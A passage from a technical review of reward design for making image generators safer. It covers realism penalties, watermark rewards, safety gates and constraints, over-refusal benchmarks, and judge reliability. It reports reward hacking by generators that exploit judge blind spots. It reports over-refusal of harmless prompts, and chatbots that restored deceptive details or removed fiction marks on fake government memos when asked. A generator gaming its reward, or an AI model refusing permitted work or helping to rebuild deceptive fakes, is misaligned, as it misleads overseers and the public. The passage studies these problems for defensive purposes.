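Ye and colleagues' results show that measures of realism can give opposite results for the same training. Tuning with HPSv2.1 lowered the detector scores from both Effort and GPT-5, which indicates less realism, but raised the generator's win rate against real photographs from 12.6% to 19.1%, which indicates more. Asking a vision-language model "would a viewer take this for a photograph?" comes closer to measuring what the penalty is for, but the model too may judge a picture unconvincing because of a small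 flaw in a corner that a user can crop out.

The penalty would be easy to reverse in an open model. RealGen's training is short enough that a determined user could restore the realism on rented hardware. A user who needs only a few pictures could instead redraw the generator's output with another tool.

### A penalty on false depictions of real people and events

A narrower penalty applies only where realism could mislead:

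r = q − λ·R(x₀)·D(x₀, c),

where D is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the picture presents a real person, institution or public event in a way that is false. With the numbers from the portrait example, D = 0 for an invented person, so the photographic version keeps its 0.9 and beats the drawing. For a picture of an election worker stuffing a ballot box, D is close to 1, and the drawing wins as long as λ is above 0.25. ChatGPT's cartoons are what a generator trained this way might produce, although OpenAI could equally have got them by rewriting the prompts.

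The judge only has to assess whether a picture could pass for a record of something specific and public. It doesn't have to establish whether the event really happened, which would be impossible for news that breaks after its training, because a generated picture of a flood is not a record of the flood even if there was one. The judge needs the prompt as well as the picture, some means of recognising public figures, such as names or face vectors, and a list of sensitive subjects such as voting, arrests, disasters and official documents.

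For documents, R should measure how authentic the format looks. The fake memo and fake executive order in the Brennan Center's tests contain no skin, hands or background blur, so a score for photographic realism has little to measure. Their credibility comes from the letterhead, the seal and clean text. Norden noted that generators often added government seals and the names of actual officials without being asked.

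This penalty still hurts harmless work, though less than the general penalty does. A realistic reconstruction of a historical event for a school book would lose reward, as would political satire. Politicians also make such material of themselves. Robinson, a fellow at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, wrote that a campaign video by the New York politician Andrew Cuomo was not meant to make voters think it was real, but still risked muddling the truth. A consent record would not settle this case, because Cuomo can agree to the use of his likeness but not on behalf of the viewers who might be misled.

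The easiest way to hack this penalty is to change the one detail that triggers it. Ahmed describes two cases that show how this works in practice, whether or not a reward was behind them:

- Asked for someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway's generator drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The testers uploaded the result to Gemini, which put the ballots back.
- In the spring, a slower "thinking" version of ChatGPT refused to make a Homeland Security memo but offered one marked as fictional. It would not remove the mark afterwards. The faster version of the same product did so on request.

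According to Norden, the thinking version also offered to change the name to the "Department of Hypothetical Security", and the faster version changed it back. By October, OpenAI had closed this gap. The faster version drew a cartoon of the memo, and the thinking version refused.

A judge that saw only the ordinary mail or the marked memo would have correctly rated it harmless. To prevent such results, the reward has to account for how easily the deception could be restored. The developer could have an editing model try a standard set of changes and score the worst result. This would multiply the computation needed for each training picture. Applied literally, it would also penalize too many harmless pictures, because a good editor can turn almost any photograph of a mailbox into fake evidence of ballot fraud. A rule that needs less computation is to reward a change to the whole picture,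 such as a cartoon style, more than a swapped object. A cartoon can also be redrawn as a photograph, but this takes more work than restoring one detail, and it fails if the second generator blocks requests for the entire fake.

### A reward for carrying a readable mark

The third approach leaves realism alone and rewards the generator for pictures that software can identify as generated. The mark is usually an invisible watermark, a pattern that encodes a string of bits. The reward could be

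r = q + λ·W(T(x₀)),

where T is a random change such as cropping, resizing or compression, and W is the share of bits that a decoder reads correctly afterwards. An unmarked picture would get about half the bits right by chance. With a 48-bit string and a threshold of 40 correct bits, random guessing would pass about once in 600,000 pictures.

This judge needs the least information of the three. It needs the decoder and the expected string but nothing about people, events or intentions, and its score is objective.

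#### Experiments on learned marks

*Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is a close precedent from text generation that uses the watermark detector as the reward model. Training alternates between the detector, which learns to score the language model's text above human-written text, and the language model, which learns to raise that score while a drift penalty keeps it close to the original model. The loop resembles Adv-GRPO, except that the generator is rewarded for being recognised instead of for escaping recognition. The two models therefore cooperate and learn a shared watermark.

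An image generator can also learn to watermark its output without any reward. *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (2023) describes embedding the same string of bits in every training picture, after which the generator reproduces the string in its own pictures. Some of the paper's experiments used pictures of only 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. Unlike this method, a reward can be applied to a generator that is already trained, and it can directly favor marks that survive compression and cropping.

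In *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025) add a watermark without changing the generator. At each denoising step, the method calculates which small change would make the mark easier for an existing decoder to read and steers the picture that way. The calculation also covers altered versions of the picture, which makes the mark more robust. They report no significant change to the picture and no loss of quality or variety. The method suits a hosted service, but users of an open model can skip the steering, so an open model has to have the mark in its weights.

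Reinforcement learning can also improve the judge. *WMVLM* (2026) uses GRPO to train a vision-language model that rates the quality and security of watermarks. Its ratings could supplement the count of correctly decoded bits, because a generator rewarded only for that count might learn a watermark that decodes well but leaves a visible pattern.

#### Costs and weaknesses

The mark has little effect on harmless users, who keep their realistic pictures, but it can cause problems when they edit real photographs. If a news photographer uses a generator to remove dust spots from a photograph, the result carries the same mark as an invented scene, and a viewer who checks for the mark may dismiss the photograph as fake. To prevent this, the mark would have to distinguish edited pictures from fully generated ones, which a single string cannot do.

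A generator could earn the reward with a mark that survives only the changes used in training. If T includes cropping and compression but not photographing a screen, training doesn't reward the mark for surviving that. Someone who learns the pattern can also discredit a real photograph by adding the pattern to it. If the generator's weights are open, someone can remove the mark by training with −W in place of W. RealGen's training might remove the mark by accident, because a detector that associates the mark with generated pictures would reward pictures without it.

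Even a durable mark helps only if people or software check for it. The California AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires companies to put provenance data into the pictures they generate and to offer free detection tools. After that date, the Brennan Center again showed generated pictures to chatbots, which still failed to identify them as AI-generated. Most did not check for the labels, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*.

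The law does not require a company's marks to be readable by anyone else's tools. Google's detector reads the marks on Gemini's pictures, but ChatGPT may not. Norden would like to see a common standard, or at least tools that read marks across companies. For a reward that scores these marks, the choice of decoder therefore matters more than the strength of the mark. A generator trained with a decoder that only its developer holds will produce pictures that the developer can identify but that pass as photographs everywhere else.

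## Combining safety with faithfulness to the prompt

For most prompts, the safety and faithfulness scores agree. The most faithful picture of three giraffes, for example, is also harmless. The scores conflict when the prompt asks for something harmful, because the most faithful picture is then harmful too. Leaving such prompts out of training doesn't help, because a safety penalty only has an effect when the model generates harmful pictures.

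Developers can combine the two scores in four main ways:

- A weighted sum adds a safety score to the faithfulness score.
- A gate counts faithfulness only if the picture is safe.
- A constraint maximises faithfulness while keeping harmful pictures below a set rate, with a multiplier that training adjusts.
- A changed target measures faithfulness against a safer version of the request.

### Weighted sums

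Suppose a user asks for a nude photograph of a named actress, and the generator makes four pictures. A and D are nudes of her, B shows her dressed, and C shows little more than the room. Let f be a picture's faithfulness, and let s be 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is harmful. The weighted sum is

r = f + λ·s.

The last four columns of the table give each picture's advantage under different rewards. Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely.

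| Picture | f | Safe? | f alone | Sum, λ = 0.3 | Sum, λ = 1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | No | 1.03 | 0.76 | −0.72 | −0.82 |
| B | 0.6 | Yes | −0.09 | 0.76 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| C | 0.2 | Yes | −1.59 | −1.68 | 0.24 | 0 |
| D | 0.8 | No | 0.65 | 0.15 | −1.04 | −0.82 |

With λ = 0.3, training reinforces the nude A as strongly as the clothed portrait B, even though the judge classified both correctly. A's reward is 0.9 and the group's average is 0.625 + 0.5λ, so training reinforces A until λ reaches 0.55. Above 0.85, it also reinforces C, which is safe but nearly useless.

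The right range differs from prompt to prompt. In general, training reinforces a harmful picture with above-average faithfulness until λ exceeds

(f of that picture − average f) / p,

where p is the share of safe pictures in the group. If only B were safe, λ would have to exceed 1.1. If none of the four were safe, no weight would be large enough. All four would get the same safety score, so the differences in faithfulness would decide the advantages, and training would reinforce the best match to the harmful request. This is most likely early in training, when the generator still complies with most such requests. A graded safety score helps because it can favour the least explicit of four explicit pictures.

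To choose weights, a developer also needs to know how much each score varies. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) trains a model to rewrite prompts, using a safety score from Q16 plus a weighted CLIP score. The Q16 score can run from 0 to 1, whereas CLIP scores tend to stay in a narrow band. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, concept erasure that badly damaged a generator lowered its average CLIP score only from 0.313 to 0.179. With equal weights, a large difference in Q16 scores would outweigh almost any difference in faithfulness.

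Standardising each score within the group first, as in RealGen, makes the scores comparable but doesn't determine how to weight them. If the two scores for the four pictures above were standardised and added with equal weight, picture A would still have a slightly positive advantage.

Adding a reward also slows improvement on the others. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) combined rewards for text match, human preference and GenEval accuracy with equal weights, and each score improved more slowly than when the model was trained on that reward alone. None of the three was a safety reward, but adding one would probably have the same effect. Published results offer little help in choosing weights, since ForceForget's results varied too erratically across weights to show which balance works best.

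### Gates

The simplest gate multiplies the two scores:

r = s·f.

A and D now earn 0, B earns 0.6 and C earns 0.2. Because zero is the lowest possible reward, a harmful picture can never score above its group's average, so training never reinforces it.

This holds only if the judge gives a correct yes-or-no verdict. Many developers would instead multiply f by the estimated probability that the picture is safe. If a detector gives A a 70% chance of being safe, A's reward is 0.63, which is higher than B's. *SafeCap* (2026) uses a soft multiplicative reward like this for a vision-language model's answers, so that the reward drops quickly for high-risk answers but stays positive for safe and useful ones.

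A hard gate also has drawbacks. If all four pictures are harmful, they all get zero reward and the generator learns nothing from the group, though this is still better than reinforcing the most faithful one. A safe but completely irrelevant picture also gets zero, the same as a harmful picture. Adding a small bonus for safety, as in r = s·(f + 0.1), gives the safe picture a higher reward than the harmful one.

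False alarms are more serious. Suppose all four pictures are harmless, with the same faithfulness scores as before, and the judge wrongly flags the best one. Under the gate, that picture's advantage is −1.26, the lowest in the group, so an oversensitive judge trains the generator to avoid good pictures. In a weighted sum with λ = 0.6, the advantage is −0.73.

For sexual pictures of identifiable people, the gate's severity seems justified because missing a case of abuse does much more damage than a wrongful penalty. The gate can also account for consent by setting s to 1 when a consent record permits the picture. Judgments about whether a realistic picture would deceive people are less certain, so a weighted penalty seems more suitable for them.

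A developer can also turn parts of the reward on or off depending on the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this for instructions and style. Its reward for following the prompt strictly applies only when the prompt calls for strictness, because someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may not mind a few added flowers. Its rewards that guard against reward hacking likewise apply only where the failure they target conflicts with what the user wants.

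None of these is a safety gate, but a safety penalty could work the same way and avoid false alarms on harmless prompts. However, it would miss prompts that look harmless but still produce nudity, and I2P contains many of these.

### A constraint with an adjustable multiplier

With a constraint, the developer chooses an acceptable rate of harmful pictures instead of a weight. Let h be 1 for a harmful picture and 0 for a safe one. The aim is to

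maximise the average of f, subject to: average of h ≤ ε.

Training uses the reward f − μ·h and updates the multiplier μ after each batch:

μ ← max(0, μ + η·(H − ε)),

where H is the share of harmful pictures in the batch and η sets the size of the adjustment. While the generator makes too many harmful pictures, the penalty grows. Once it is below the limit, the penalty shrinks.

In the example with the actress, μ has the same effect as λ in the weighted sum. With ε = 0.01, η = 0.5 and half the pictures harmful, each update adds 0.245 to μ. After three updates μ is 0.735, which is above the threshold of 0.55, so training starts to discourage A. Nobody had to work out that threshold in advance. A maximum rate is also easier to explain to a regulator than a weight of 0.55.

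*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) describes two general weaknesses of such methods. The multiplier can swing back and forth, which makes training unstable, and the method enforces safety only on average. Suppose a generator produces a nude of one particular person whenever a prompt names that person, but no other harmful pictures. It would meet a 1% limit if only 1 in 100 test prompts named that person. A developer could set a separate limit for each kind of request, but not for every possible victim.

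Groups without any safe pictures are a problem here too. If h is a yes-or-no score, raising μ lowers all four rewards equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. The multiplier may then keep growing without effect and be far too large by the time safe pictures appear.

The method can also take a lot of computation. According to *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026), some earlier constrained diffusion methods retrain the network for each new value of the multiplier. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) instead adjusts the multiplier during reinforcement learning for text-to-image generation. Its constraint is meant to stop the generator from reproducing memorised training images, so the paper shows that the technique can be applied to image generators but not how well it would suppress nudity.

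### SafeDiffusion-R1: changing the target

In the first three designs, the judge still measures faithfulness against the harmful request. SafeDiffusion-R1, which Kumar and colleagues published in May 2026, changes the text that the judge compares the picture with. The judge is the preference model HPSv2, which is built on CLIP and gives every picture and text a vector of length 1. The reward takes four steps:

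1. The judge embeds five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material".
2. The method subtracts the average unsafe vector from the average safe one and scales the result to length 1. This is the safety direction v, which stays fixed during training.
3. For a prompt with vector z, it calculates z·v. If the result is negative, the prompt counts as unsafe, and the method moves its vector towards safety:

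   z′ = (z + α·v) / ‖z + α·v‖, with α = 0.5.

4. The reward is the picture's vector multiplied by z′, or by the original z if the prompt counts as safe.

The generator still receives the user's original prompt, so it learns to respond to a harmful request with a picture that fits a safer version of that request.

As a two-dimensional example, let the safety direction be v = (1, 0) and the prompt be z = (−0.6, 0.8). The negative first number means the prompt is unsafe, and the second number represents everything else in the request, such as the person and the setting. Adding 0.5·v gives (−0.1, 0.8), and scaling to length 1 gives z′ ≈ (−0.12, 0.99).

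| Picture | Vector | Plain reward | Steered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful match | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Safer picture with the same setting | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Safe but unrelated picture | (1, 0) | −0.60 | −0.12 |

Steering reverses the order of the first two pictures and keeps the unrelated one's score far below theirs. Because the score is graded, it can also rank four explicit pictures by how close they come to the safer request, so a group with no safe pictures still gives useful feedback.

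A fixed α may be too weak for very explicit prompts. For the prompt (−0.9, 0.44), the harmful match scores 0.93 after steering, while the safer picture (0, 1) scores only 0.74. In two dimensions, the harmful match scores higher whenever the prompt's first number is below −0.8. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, so few prompts are likely to lie that close to the unsafe direction, but the example shows that steering provides no guarantee comparable to that of a hard gate.

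The check in step 3 covers only the prompt. If a harmless-looking prompt produces a nude image, the reward compares the image with the unsteered text and does not penalize the nudity. Kumar and colleagues' pseudocode leaves out the check and steers every prompt, so it is unclear which version their experiments used.

#### What happened with a pure penalty

Kumar and colleagues trained the generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, on about 1,900 requests for nudity, written with the chatbot Grok, and more than 7,100 prompts in the style of GenEval. GRPO compared 16 pictures per prompt, and training changed about 2.4 million of roughly 860 million weights. They also trained the generator with other rewards. The table's unsafe score is NudeNet's average score on nudity prompts.

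| Reward | Unsafe score | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.99 | 90.91 | 27.07 |
| Match harmless prompts, avoid matching nudity prompts | 0.246 | 99.59 | 28.76 |
| The same, with a fixed penalty from a vision-language model | 0.151 | 103.40 | 28.44 |
| Pure penalty for matching nudity prompts | 0.018 | 167.49 | 23.31 |
| Steering | 0.002 | 98.52 | 28.74 |

The pure penalty almost eliminated nudity, but training produced blurred, structureless images, because an image that resembles nothing also avoids matching the prompt. *GuardPaint* (2026) describes a similar failure in a method that trains on a marked region of each image. Without a cap on the reward for moving away from unsafe examples, the model could suppress everything in the region and produce incoherent output.

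Steering scored far better than the other rewards on nudity and kept FID close to the second reward's. The reward did not use NudeNet, so the low unsafe score is good evidence that the generator really changed. The comparison rewards were less predictable. The second row used about 7,000 harmless prompts. The unsafe score was 0.700 with 2,000 harmless prompts and 0.816 with 100,000. Nudity prompts made up only about 2% of the largest set, which may explain its poor result, but they made up almost half of the smallest set. Differences between training runs may therefore matter as much here as the choice of reward.

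#### Two variants behind the headline figures

Kumar and colleagues report in their abstract that nudity detections on I2P fell from 646 to 15 and that the share of inappropriate images, as measured by Q16, fell from 48.9% to 18.07%, but no single model achieved both results. On their project page, the main variant has 31 detections, and the 15 comes from an "aggressive" variant, whose target is not pulled towards any safe phrases.

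| Model | All detections | Breasts, genitalia and buttocks | Inappropriate pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 646 | 304 | 48.9% |
| Main variant | 31 | 4 | 18.07% |
| Aggressive variant | 15 | 3 | 33.43% |

The aggressive variant's lead on nudity nearly disappears when the count excludes feet, bellies and armpits. The aggressive variant is also much worse on the broader measure, so the main variant is clearly the better model.

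Although its harmful training prompts were all about nudity, the share of inappropriate pictures for violent prompts also fell, surprisingly, from 46.3% to 17.33%. One possible reason is that the safe phrases also mention violence, gore and weapons, so the safety direction may cover more than sex. The choice of phrases can also do damage, as a variant with a longer and more varied list scored only 10.8% on GenEval.

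#### Effects on harmless prompts

The main variant's GenEval score rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. Much of the gain probably came from its training prompts, most of which were of the same type as the test prompts. Accuracy on pictures with two objects rose from 39.65% to 61.36%, while counting accuracy fell slightly. A version trained only on nudity prompts scored 44.12%. This result is more informative for safety because it suggests that the steering itself did not harm these abilities.

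On COCO captions, however, FID worsened from 37.35 to 52.28. Kumar and colleagues attribute this mainly to training on generated pictures, which differ from COCO's photographs, and argue that FID does not directly measure how good a picture looks. Their argument is fair, and the CLIP score barely changed, from 0.313 to 0.311, but they also cite a high FID as evidence against the pure penalty. The rise in FID probably reflects a real change in style, even if the pictures still show the right objects.

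### SC-DPO: safety in preference pairs

Training on fixed pairs can combine the scores too, because the developer decides which picture in each pair counts as the better one. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, call their method SC-DPO. They score each picture as

R_λ = R − λ·C,

where R comes from PickScore, the preference model, and C is a safety cost. The picture with the higher total becomes the preferred one, and ordinary DPO follows.

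Ruan and colleagues trained a small network on top of a frozen CLIP image encoder to predict the cost, using 80,000 pairs of pictures in which GPT-4o had judged which was more harmful. An extra loss keeps the costs of harmless pictures close to their average, so that trivial differences in cost between them do not override real differences in quality.

If A and B from the earlier example were paired, with a cost of 1 for A and 0 for B, B would become the preferred picture once λ exceeded 0.3. Raising λ further would change nothing for this pair, because DPO uses only the order of the two pictures, so λ affects training only when it changes that order.

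Of the 10,000 training pairs, 7,000 are for harmful prompts. For each of these, GPT-4 rewrote the prompt and an image generator edited the harmful picture to match the new wording. The two pictures share most of their content, which helps the model being trained learn which part to change. The other 3,000 pairs each contain two safe pictures for a harmless prompt, and they teach the model what people like.

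Despite the method's name, λ is fixed. Ruan and colleagues tried three values:

| λ | Inappropriate pictures on I2P | CLIP score on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26.04% | 26.54 |
| 0.15 | 22.12% | 26.46 |
| 0.25 | 21.48% | 25.97 |

They chose λ = 0.15. Higher values added little safety and reduced faithfulness further. They explain that with a large enough λ, the safer image is preferred in every pair, and the method becomes AlignGuard, which trains only on safety preferences. The pattern makes sense, but the figures are imprecise. The main results give 17.07% for the chosen method instead of 22.12%, a larger difference than the one between the results for the lowest and highest λ.

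In those main results, the share of inappropriate pictures for sexual prompts fell from 54.14% with Stable Diffusion v1.5 to 14.61%, but for prompts about illegal activities it rose from 10.18% to 19.81%. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their training data had too few such examples. For ordinary prompts, scores from the preference model ImageReward rose from 0.161 to 0.282 after training, compared with −0.106 for AlignGuard. This supports combining safety with quality, though some of the gain may come simply from the 3,000 harmless pairs.

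### Over-refusal

A generator can also become too cautious, refusing harmless requests or spoiling the results. Ziheng Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *OVERT*, a benchmark for refusals with 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky, such as one for a Minecraft tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks. They wrote the prompts with Gemini 2.0 Flash, removed harmful ones, and kept those that Chameleon-7B often refused. A companion set contains 1,785 harmful prompts.

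The evaluation covered five systems and used a sample of 1,800 harmless prompts for most of them. A system's response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if the system refused or produced a harmless picture.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through its programming interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
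| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3 on the web | 51.7% | 82.5% |

These systems are no longer current, and the prompts were selected to provoke refusals, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. A more useful result is the rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal across systems and types of harm. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off.

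It seems that better judgement about which prompts to refuse can improve both safety and faithfulness to the prompt. When used through its API, DALL-E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and also handled more of the harmful ones safely. Some refusals clearly came from poor judgement. At least one system refused to draw a video game about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted a request to show real smugglers planning them.

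Rewriting the prompts reduced refusals but was not a good remedy, because the new wording kept the original meaning for only 66.2% of the prompts about sexual content and 44% of those about illegal activities.

#### Spoiled pictures

OVERT counts a response as a refusal if the system returns no picture or a blacked-out one. A generator trained with a safety reward usually returns a picture even when it is overcautious. It might ignore part of a harmless prompt or add clothes to a marble statue, and a benchmark that counts only refusals would miss these errors.

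Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested whether eight safety methods for Stable Diffusion v1.4 cause such damage. They used TIFA, in which a vision-language model answers more than 25,000 questions about pictures made from about 4,000 prompts, to check for the objects, colours, numbers and relationships in each prompt. The table shows some of the results. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that still produced nudity, averaged over five test sets.

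| Method | Attack success | FID | CLIP score | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.6% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 |

DES lowered the generator's TIFA score even though it improved FID. The loss was especially clear on food, where the TIFA score fell from 84.1 to 71.1. GenEval scores also fell for all eight methods, by 40.5% for MACE. Kumar and colleagues also measured a lower GenEval score for RECE than for the original model, so the finding does not depend on one team's set-up.

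Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the text encoder, the part of the generator that turns prompts into vectors. Many safety methods retrain it, which can push the vectors of harmless prompts closer together and change which ones are closest to each other. The vector for "three golden retrievers" may end up close to the vector for a prompt about a cat. The methods that pushed the vectors together most also had the largest drops in TIFA score.

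SAGE, the method the paper proposes, adds two losses to DES. One keeps the vectors as spread out as before, and the other preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. SAGE recovered most of the lost accuracy while attack success stayed close to DES's level, which is further evidence against a fixed trade-off.

SafeDiffusion-R1 may avoid this damage because it retrains the denoising network instead of the text encoder, and its GenEval results suggest that it does. But its training reward compares the whole image with the whole prompt, as the CLIP score does. A reward based on TIFA-style questions would more reliably detect a missing object or the wrong number of objects.

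#### Rewards that discourage over-refusal

A developer can also make unnecessary caution less rewarding. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) does this for a language model that has to write a plan before it answers. A safe answer earns a base reward of +2 if the plan is correct, but −0.5 if the plan is wrong. To earn the full reward, the model therefore has to recognise what the threat is rather than refuse everything. An image generator that writes a plan before drawing could be trained similarly.

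For other generators, the choice of harmless training prompts probably matters more. SafeDiffusion-R1's harmless prompts are mostly about counting and arranging objects, so they are nothing like requests for nudity. They help preserve general ability but teach the generator little about the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. Prompts for swimwear, medical drawings, breastfeeding and classical sculpture would teach this better, especially if each were paired with a similarly worded harmful prompt, as in OVERT's paired sets. The judge then has to tell the two apart, because every time it wrongly flags an image for the harmless prompt, it trains the generator to produce worse images for that prompt.

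## Checking whether the judge can be trusted

A judge can be accurate enough to estimate how much harmful material a generator makes and still be too inaccurate to train it. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct the overall estimate, but training uses each picture's score even when that score is wrong.

### Measuring harm and training against it

Suppose 1% of a generator's pictures are harmful, and a judge correctly classifies 95% of the harmful pictures and 95% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 pictures, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

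This does little harm to a measurement. If h is the true share of harmful pictures, the judge flags a share of 0.95·h + 0.05·(1 − h). It flagged 5.9%, so

h = (0.059 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 1%,

which is correct. Training allows no such correction, because nobody knows which 95 flags are the right ones. About five in six penalties would fall on harmless pictures.

With prompts that ask for something harmful, most pictures are harmful and misses become the bigger problem. Suppose the judge misses 2% of harmful pictures, and gives a reward of 1 to pictures it considers safe and 0 to the rest. If all 16 pictures in a GRPO group are harmful, the chance that at least one passes is

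1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%.

If the judge wrongly passes exactly one of the 16 pictures, that picture's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, and each of the other 15 gets about −0.26. The generator then learns to make the misjudged picture more often, when it would have learned nothing from this group with a perfect judge.

Misses do less damage when the group also contains safe pictures. If eight pictures are safe and the judge passes one of the eight harmful ones, the nine passing pictures each get an advantage of only 0.88. The danger is therefore greatest early in training.

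The calculation assumes that misses are random, but a judge tends to keep missing the same kinds of picture. Suppose it catches every explicit picture except grainy black-and-white ones, which make up 2% of the explicit pictures in the original test set. Training favours that style, so the generator produces more of it. Once half of the explicit pictures it generates are grainy and black-and-white, the judge misses 50% of them, even though it would still catch 98% on the original test set.

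### Reward hacking

In experiments with quality rewards, generators readily exploit such gaps. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards, including the preference model HPS and an object detector. Each reward improved the measures closest to it and worsened others. HPS led to oversaturated colours, and the detector led to plain scenes built around a single object. Using both reduced these effects but did not remove them. With every reward, the generator also drew obvious faults such as duplicated limbs.

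Hong and colleagues then tested the judges on 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had a visible fault. HPS gave the faultless picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, barely above chance. A vision-language model trained to check prompt faithfulness gave both pictures the same score in 149 pairs. A judge the researchers built from about 200 example pictures scored the faultless picture higher in 80% of pairs, and adding it to HPS raised a separate realism score from 0.45 to 0.58.

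A developer can use the same kind of test before safety training, although these experiments did not test safety. Each pair of pictures would differ only in whether intimate parts are exposed, or in whether an edit has made a person's clothing more revealing. If the judge often gives both pictures the same score, training on its scores can't teach the generator the difference.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes the same problem in a stronger generator, FLUX.2-dev. When the researchers trained it on a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising while the actual quality soon levelled off and then fell. Their remedy is a set of detectors for known exploits, which act as vetoes. If z is a picture's standardised preference score and v is 1 when a detector finds an exploit, the score becomes

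z − v·max(z, 0).

A picture with an exploit loses any above-average preference score. Pictures without exploits get no bonus, so the generator has no incentive to optimize for the detectors' outputs as a goal in itself.

Some of the detectors compare the new picture with one that the frozen original model made for the same prompt. The researchers used this to catch drift towards photographic realism in cartoons, which is hard to judge from a single picture. A similar comparison could reveal sexualisation. If the original model draws a cyclist in a jersey and the tuned one keeps drawing her with less clothing, that is a warning sign even if neither picture is explicit.

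This veto would be too weak on its own for NCII, because it only reduces the preference score to the average, and the picture can still earn a high reward for prompt faithfulness. The detectors also cover only exploits that someone has already noticed, and they all rely on a single vision-language model, so its blind spots affect them all.

### Quality rewards that work against safety

Developers usually combine a safety reward with a quality reward, so they need to check both. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, April 2026) showed that an ordinary quality reward can favour sexualised pictures. It used prompts for full-body photographs of people doing everyday things, such as holding a book or eating a pizza, and varied the person's gender and ethnicity.

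For each prompt, the program adjusted the starting noise in 100 steps to raise the score from a reward model, and left the generator unchanged. A classifier sorted the pictures from before and after the adjustment into four levels of sexual content. Every level above "neutral" counted as sexual.

Optimising for PickScore, the preference model, raised the share of sexual pictures by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male ones, averaged over three generators. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. After optimisation, some of the women wore less clothing or held sexual poses, though nothing in the prompt called for either.

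The experiment searched for better noise and did not retrain the generators, so the 19 points don't predict what a training run would do. The search can also find extreme pictures that training might never reach. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers may flag some groups more readily than others. But the skin measurement doesn't depend on the classifier and shows a gap in the same direction, so the gap is probably real.

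The result matters for methods such as SC-DPO, which takes its quality score from PickScore. If undressing a woman raises the quality score, the safety penalty must exceed that gain before it discourages such images. A penalty weight that is large enough for pictures of men may therefore be too small for pictures of women, and a test that reports one average for both would hide the difference.

#### Attractive faces

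*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) traced another bias to the people who supply the preferences. In its October study, 47 participants ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

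Preference models have learned the same bias. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and measured how each affected the scores. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). It ranked fourth for ImageReward, whose annotation instructions put less emphasis on personal taste.

This study did retrain two generators, Stable Diffusion v1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator with PickScore. In both, the faces became more attractive on average during training, and noticeably younger and more female. In a separate test, optimising the starting noise for HPSv2.1 overrode the prompt. For "a photo of an unattractive face", the attractiveness of one generator's pictures rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

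Together, the two studies suggest a serious risk. If one part of a reward makes people look younger and another makes women look more sexual, the combination could make adults in sexual images look more like minors. Neither study tested for this, so developers who use these preference models should test for it themselves.

Mannering and colleagues also offer a correction that subtracts the part of the score that attractiveness predicts. They fitted it on 1,000 pictures and tested it on 9,000 others. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. A developer could try the same correction with a sexual-content score in place of attractiveness, though it could remove only what the detector recognises.

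#### Child abuse material in preference data

PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset collected through a web application where anonymous users entered prompts and picked the image they preferred. According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, an earlier audit found that Pick-a-Pic contained child sexual abuse material.

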